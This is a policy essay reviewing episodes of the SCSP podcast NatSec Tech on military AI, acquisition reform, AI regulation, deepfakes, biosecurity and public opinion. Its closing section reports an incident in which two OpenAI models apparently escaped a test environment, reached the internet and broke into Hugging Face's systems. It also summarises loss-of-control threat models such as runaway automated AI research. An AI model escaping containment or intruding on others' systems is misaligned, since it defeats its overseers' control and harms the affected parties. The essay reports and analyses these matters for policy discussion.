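Hegseth's plan creates managers of this kind, called portfolio acquisition executives. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives them authority to move money and change a system's features. The Army is merging its buying offices into six portfolios, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Another Cipher Brief article lists the plan's main ideas, including "increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk", which means the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops don't have to wait for perfect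 equipment.

In *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed* (2025), Blank celebrated the end of the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced in 1962. This was somewhat premature, because the department's strategy still lists reforming that system's successor as a task, and Congress still approves much of the money programme by programme.

By February he was more worried, and Blank (2026) warned that the new organisation risked "making the wrong things go faster". In *Solving Yesterday's Problems Will Kill You*, he proposes a routine for finding problems in the field before a portfolio office starts buying, and for passing what one unit learns to the others. This is a better argument than just calling for speed. But the routine would be hard to sustain for an organisation that has just reorganised its buying offices, because somebody has to keep visiting the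 brigades after attention to the reform fades.

### "IEDs that fly"

Pete Newell once ran the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which got new equipment to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan outside the usual process. In May 2026 (episode 102), he talked to Meserve about drones. According to SCSP's description, he called them "IEDs that fly", referring to the improvised explosive devices, or homemade bombs, that killed many American soldiers in those wars. His main point, according to the same description, was that the military's biggest hurdle is institutional inertia, not technology.

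An article in The Cipher Brief, written from inside the same force, explains the comparison between drones and the bombs used in Iraq and Afghanistan, and credits a version of the phrase to the website War on the Rocks. The bombs varied so much that no single defence worked against all of them. One set off by a footstep in Helmand needed a different defence from an armour-piercing one in Baghdad. The United States spent more than $75 billion on the problem, set up a special organisation and, in the article's words, "lost that fight anyway". Drones vary at least as much, from small ones that attack a platoon to Houthi ones that fly 1,500 kilometres. Washington again wants one consolidated solution.

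Newell and Blank agree partly because they have worked together. They helped create Hacking for Defense, a Stanford course in which students work on military problems, and Newell's company, BMNT, sells this kind of problem-finding to the government. The line about "buying the wrong things faster" in the description of Newell's episode closely resembles Blank's warning from three months earlier. Because the two share a method and have overlapping careers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

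Still, other evidence supports them. In Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops, about ten Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy and put two NATO battalions out of action, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The NATO armies could have bought similar drones, but they lacked the Ukrainians' practice in using them and hiding from them. The Belfer Center's *Closing the Loop* (2026) also treats the obstacles to small drones as systematic, so that any American brigade would meet them.

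Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force general, and Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, discussed uncrewed systems more broadly in episode 41. In his writing on Ukraine, Ryan puts less emphasis on purchasing than Newell does and more on how quickly each army learns. He argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that Russia was getting better at learning. If he is right, faster purchasing would solve only part of the problem, because troops also have to change how they train and fight.

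Ukraine is also an imperfect guide to a war over Taiwan, the conflict that worries Washington most. Many of the small drones used in Ukraine fly 10 or 20 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Small Wars Journal's *Small Drones, Big Limits* (2025) called for a smarter strategy soon after Hegseth ordered large numbers of small, cheap drones for the troops.

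Will Marshall, who runs the satellite company Planet Labs, described how daily satellite images and AI help Ukraine spot threats and direct its drones (episode 93). He said journalists and aid groups can also use the images. Jay Raymond, the first head of the Space Force, discussed using AI to track nearly 13,000 active satellites, up from 1,500 in 2019 (episode 92).

Steve Bowsher explained how In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA helped to found, picks commercial technology for government customers (episode 86). Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, talked about getting technology to troops quickly, which his company would profit from (episode 83). André Loesekrug-Pietri, a European guest, complained about "innovation theater", or talking about new technology without changing how organisations work (*André Loesekrug-Pietri on Reinventing the West's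 Industrial and Military Edge*, 2026).

### Is slow adoption the main danger?

An army that takes years to field a weapon will lose ground to one that improves its weapons every few weeks, and its soldiers will suffer for the delay. This is a strong argument for buying drones faster, but a weaker one for adopting AI that helps choose targets, because an army can field such a system quickly without knowing how often it will be wrong.

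Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon needs AI but has no good way to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. Software that recognizes tanks in test images may fail in snow or smoke, or when the enemy camouflages the tanks. Kuntz sees this unpredictability as a threat to both military effectiveness and compliance with the laws of war.

An earlier example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot had been in service for years, so nobody had rushed it into the field. A Pentagon advisory board later found that its operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. A person was there to decide whether to fire, but had only seconds to do so and little reason to doubt the system.

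The 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and rigorous testing of autonomous weapons. But in May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls for the Army to lead the change in technology but warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

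Knack, Shute and Ashurst argue in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026) that effective assurance, meaning checks that a system is safe and reliable, lets organisations adopt AI quickly. CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026) introduces an interview in which Shanahan discusses how the Pentagon can balance speed and safety.

How quickly users find out about mistakes probably matters most. A unit that flies cheap drones every day sees within hours which ones fail, so it can buy early and improve the drones in use. A system that warns of war may get only a few real tests in a decade, and one that picks targets can kill people before anyone notices a fault. In these cases testing has to come first, and the guests' complaint about delay is much less convincing.

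### Limits set by AI companies

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over how the military could use the model. The dispute centered on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its limits on those two uses. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms from unfriendly countries, according to Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

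Officials have reason to object when a supplier sets the terms, because elected governments, not private companies, answer for military decisions. But a company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and it can normally decline to sell for a use it considers dangerous.

The military had adopted Claude so thoroughly that removing it would be painful. Until shortly before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September the Pentagon was still applying the label, although a federal judge had ruled its earlier punitive actions illegal, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

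Liz O'Sullivan discussed the ethics of AI in war on NatSec Tech, but the podcast doesn't seem to have devoted an episode to the limits that AI companies set. It released five episodes in the ten weeks after the Pentagon's declaration. SCSP's descriptions don't mention the dispute, though a guest may have raised it in passing. Shanahan, who ran Maven when Google pulled out, would be an obvious person to ask.

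## Episodes on AI risk, safety and regulation

SCSP wants government regulators to set the most important limits on AI but leave most uses of it alone. SCSP staff members Rama Elluru and Jenilee Keefe Singer discussed its framework for governing AI with Meserve in 2023 (episode 15), and episode 24 that autumn covered generative AI. Later episodes that deal with risk mostly cover misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as through fraud or weapons development. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people cannot correct it, appears much less often in SCSP's episode descriptions.

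### SCSP's plan for regulators

The plan relies on existing regulators. Health regulators would oversee AI in medicine and banking regulators AI in lending, because a model's danger depends on how people use it. "We cannot, nor should we, regulate every AI use case," Elluru says in Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023). Each agency would have to decide which uses warrant its attention.

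SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory designed a test for this, which they published as SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023). Suppose a company offers a chatbot that counsels depressed teenagers. (The chatbot is not SCSP's example, but the steps are SCSP's.)

1. The regulator checks quickly whether it can foresee serious harm or substantial benefit. A counselling chatbot needs a closer look, while a spam filter probably doesn't.
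2. It lists the possible harms, such as bad advice to a suicidal teenager, and scores their severity: how acute each harm is, how widely it spreads, whether it hits some groups harder and how long it lasts.
3. It scores how likely each harm is. Besides probability and frequency, this covers whether anyone would notice the problem in time and whether people can opt out. Bad advice in a private conversation would be hard to notice.
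4. It scores the benefits in a similar way, such as help at night for teenagers who have no therapist.
5. It decides whether the chatbot is "highly consequential". If so, it can encourage it, restrict it or ban it, and it should reassess from time to time.

Regulators can score in words or from 1 to 5, and they choose how much each kind of harm counts, so two regulators could assess the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions. SCSP asks them to write down their reasons and keep a public register of decisions, open to comment, which would probably do more than the scores to hold them accountable. But the register would have exceptions for national security and some company secrets, so it could leave out many of the systems that NatSec Tech's guests discuss.

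This regulatory test is unusual in giving benefits as much attention as harms. Elluru told Axios that failing to reap AI's benefits is "actually a big harm in itself". She has a point, since delaying a tool that catches cancer early would lead to deaths. But companies can promise benefits long before anyone has measured the harms.

The test also has a gap because it starts with how AI is used. A company can train a model that deceives its testers, or that contains too much information about weapons, before any health or banking regulator has a use to assess. SCSP's *Governance of Generative AI*, the paper behind episode 24, suggests that Congress consider a central AI authority to deal with problems that cut across sectors, but only over time. The paper treats faked media in the 2024 elections as the most urgent problem.

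The paper proposed a forum under the G20 for problems that cross borders. China would be a member, and some AI companies would have votes. The forum would work on criminal and terrorist use of AI, damage to society such as discrimination, and interference by one state in another. The list did not include loss of control. SCSP hoped that Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 would launch the forum. The summit did not do so, but its declaration, which the United States and China both signed, mentioned problems of control.

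### Laws in Europe and Utah

Dragoş Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU AI Act, was Meserve's guest in December 2023 (episode 35), the month negotiators agreed on the law. SCSP had presented its own test as more flexible than a "static list of technologies and applications", and the act depends heavily on lists. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on others it lists as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most uses face few new rules or none. Lists give companies more certainty because they can look up a product instead of waiting for a regulator to score it, and the European Commission can still add uses to the high-risk list.

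The act also regulates the most powerful models, whatever people use them for. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign a code of practice published in July 2025 must assess four risks, including loss of control. This covers much of the gap in SCSP's plan. But the act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it barely applies to the weapons and intelligence tools in other episodes.

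The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready.

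Utah has tried something closer to SCSP's plan. In episode 78 (June 2025), Margaret Busse, who runs the state's Department of Commerce, discussed the department's Office of AI Policy, which opened in 2024. The office studies a few uses of AI closely, starting with mental health chatbots. A company with a promising product can ask for a temporary agreement that relaxes some rules or penalties while the office watches what happens. The first agreement went to ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers.

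In 2025 the state passed a law based partly on this work. Mental health chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and their makers may not sell users' health information or use what users confide to target advertising. A company gets some legal protection if it writes and follows a safety policy. These rules are sensible, but a chatbot can meet the honesty and privacy requirements and still give terrible advice. The law also mostly excludes general-purpose chatbots, which many people confide in anyway.

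Utah's method suits products that a small office can monitor while people use them. It would work poorly for a model that might help somebody build a weapon, because the office can't test for that danger and would learn about it too late.

### Deepfakes, weapons and biological threats

In episode 89, from autumn 2025, Amber Jaycocks of the business data company Dun & Bradstreet and Mounir Ibrahim of the image verification company TruePic discussed AI-generated visuals. Deepfakes, or realistic AI fakes of real people, have made some old frauds much more convincing. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the company's finance chief and other colleagues were all deepfakes.

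One defence is software that detects fakes, but it has to keep up with every improvement in making them. TruePic's software instead attaches a cryptographic signature to a photo when the camera takes it, along with a record of the time and place. If somebody changes the image later, the signature no longer matches, which the recipient can check.

The method works well when the recipient can insist on it. An insurer, for example, can refuse to pay for a damaged car without a signed photo. It works less well on social media, where most genuine pictures have no signature, so a missing signature doesn't show that a picture is fake. A signed photo would not have helped Arup's employee either, who needed to hang up and call the finance chief on a number he already had. In its 2023 paper, SCSP wanted Congress to require platforms to support a common standard for recording where content comes from.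 TruePic helped develop the standard that SCSP gave as an example, so it would probably gain customers from such a law.

Liz O'Sullivan, who appeared on the show in 2023 (episode 12), was more critical of military AI. She is one of the few guests who have quit a job over the technology they discuss. She left the AI company Clarifai in 2019 over its military work, which included Project Maven, the drone video programme that Shanahan led. She explained her resignation in an article for the American Civil Liberties Union and campaigned against weapons that kill without a human decision.

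In December 2025, Dimitri Kusnezov, a physicist and former under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security, discussed AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats (episode 91). After leaving the department, he led the FutureSafe programme at NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, though NTI's *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD* now lists him as former staff. According to the description in NatSec Tech's *Dimitri Kusnezov on the Opportunities at the Intersection of AI* (2025), he said that the spread of AI and gene editing has made sophisticated threats easier to create, and that "fighting technology with technology is the only path forward".

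His argument starts from the fact that companies now develop AI and most of the biotechnology that worries him, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons and could keep much of the knowledge and material to themselves. Governments also have trouble predicting how these technologies will combine. "The surprises may come from the blending of different technologies," Kusnezov said at an NTI meeting. FutureSafe's answer includes AI agents that measure nuclear and biological risk in real time and a system that gives early warning of dangerous developments.

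Some evidence suggests that expert knowledge has become easier to get. NTI cites an April 2025 exercise in which AI outperformed 94% of PhD-level virologists. Laboratory work takes equipment, materials and practice as well as the ability to answer questions, but getting expert advice used to be one of the obstacles, and AI has lowered it.

"The only path forward" still goes too far, though SCSP may have condensed it from a longer answer. FutureSafe's own approach is broader, since NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe* says the programme will also develop guardrails for AI in biology. Future of Life Institute's *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*, an interview with the policy specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady, covers several defences that depend on rules, including limiting who can use the riskiest tools, checking who customers are, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Software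 can do the screening, but only a government can make every supplier use it, and without that requirement a dangerous customer will find a supplier that doesn't screen.

AI may help scientists design a vaccine in days, but testing it, manufacturing it and getting it to people during an outbreak could still take months. So it makes sense to put a lot of effort into keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them.

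### What Americans told Gallup

In October 2025 (episode 87), Elluru and Justin Lall of Gallup discussed a nationally representative poll of American adults that Gallup had conducted with SCSP that year. Respondents chose between two priorities for the government. According to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

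This result complicates the argument that competition with China requires looser rules, because 79% of the same public also said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want America to lead but would accept slower progress.

The question has flaws. It combines AI safety with data security, so people who fear stolen bank details and people who fear an uncontrollable AI give the same answer. "Maintain" also suggests that America already has AI safety rules, when it had few at the federal level, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The 80% shows a general preference for caution, but a legislator can learn little from it about any particular bill.

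When people were asked who should test AI systems before release, and could choose more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. They were more divided over who should write the rules, with 54% naming the government and 53% wanting companies to agree on a shared set.

Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48% of respondents opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked about a case in which other countries developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. A government that wants such weapons therefore has a reason to say that its rivals are ahead, even if they are not.

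Public opinion about AI has since become more pessimistic. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports the results of the follow-up poll, a web survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. More people considered themselves knowledgeable about AI (68%, up from 60%), but trust remained low and optimism about jobs and the economy had fallen. In a separate survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

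### Adoption or safety

That spring, SCSP's descriptions of the show tended to emphasize AI adoption. In March 2026, Elluru and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation reported on the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (episode 97). SCSP says their discussion highlighted a shift from "Western-centric safety concerns" to "population-scale adoption" in the Global South. Four weeks later, Raimondo and Holcomb (episode 99) emphasized making states "AI-ready" rather than "attempting to restrict the technology", according to the episode's description. The episodes with Brynjolfsson (98) and Khan (101) were also about preparing workers and students for AI.

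The description of the Delhi episode may be a fair account of the meeting. Britain called the first of these meetings the AI Safety Summit, and later hosts dropped "safety" from the name. Poorer countries also have good reason to fear missing out on a technology that could bring them cheap medical advice and teaching. But it is odd to call safety a Western concern, because a country with few doctors is less likely to catch the mistake if an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose.

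Utah poses a similar problem for Raimondo and Holcomb, as the state has promoted and restricted mental health chatbots at the same time. Under SCSP's 2023 test, regulators would weigh benefits and harms together. The two descriptions from 2026 make adoption sound like an alternative to caution, and a listener who knows only them would not know that SCSP once took a more careful position.

### Loss of control

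No title from episode 8 to episode 102 mentions loss of control or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The first seven episodes were also about other subjects, although these topics could easily have come up in one about AI in general. Guests may have discussed them in other episodes too, but the titles and short descriptions show that SCSP never advertised either as the subject of an episode in more than three years.

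Its chairman wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper that warned of Chinese sabotage, with Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe several ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand over more and more decisions to it because their rivals do, until they can't take them back. Somebody might release a powerful AI agent without safeguards. A developer might also set thousands of AI systems to work on building better AI, and the process might move too fast for anyone to supervise.

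Schmidt and his co-authors mainly propose using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from rushing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have reason to sabotage a superintelligence project because one that succeeded would let one country dominate them, and one that failed might get out of control. They could start with cyberattacks and perhaps later strike data centres.

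The comparison is shaky because a nuclear attack is hard to miss, while a country could hide the progress of an AI project. Nobody has agreed how close to superintelligence is too close, either. A rival that guessed wrong might bomb an ordinary data centre and start a war. Still, the paper treats loss of control as a problem for national security officials, so it is an obvious subject for NatSec Tech.

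The month after it came out, the show released a talk Schmidt gave at SCSP's biotechnology summit (episode 75). The description in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* mentions AI's rapid progress, its effect on industries and the underfunding of science during "intense global competition". If the description is a fair summary, Schmidt said a good deal about competition and little about the risks he had just described in print, but he may have said more about those risks than it mentions.

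By late July 2026 OpenAI had admitted that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sebastian Mallaby opened with the incident in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, an episode of another policy podcast. Morgan (2026) reports in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* that on a Stanford podcast in October, Amy Zegart and Colin Kahl discussed the incident and the need for independent testing of the most advanced models.

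Episode 102 of NatSec Tech came out on 13 May 2026, so guests up to then could not have discussed the incident, which was not yet public, or the ban on superintelligent AI that members of Congress proposed that September. The incident exposes the gap in SCSP's 2023 plan. The models were still in testing and no hospital, bank or school was using them, so it is hard to say which existing regulator would have been responsible for checking them.
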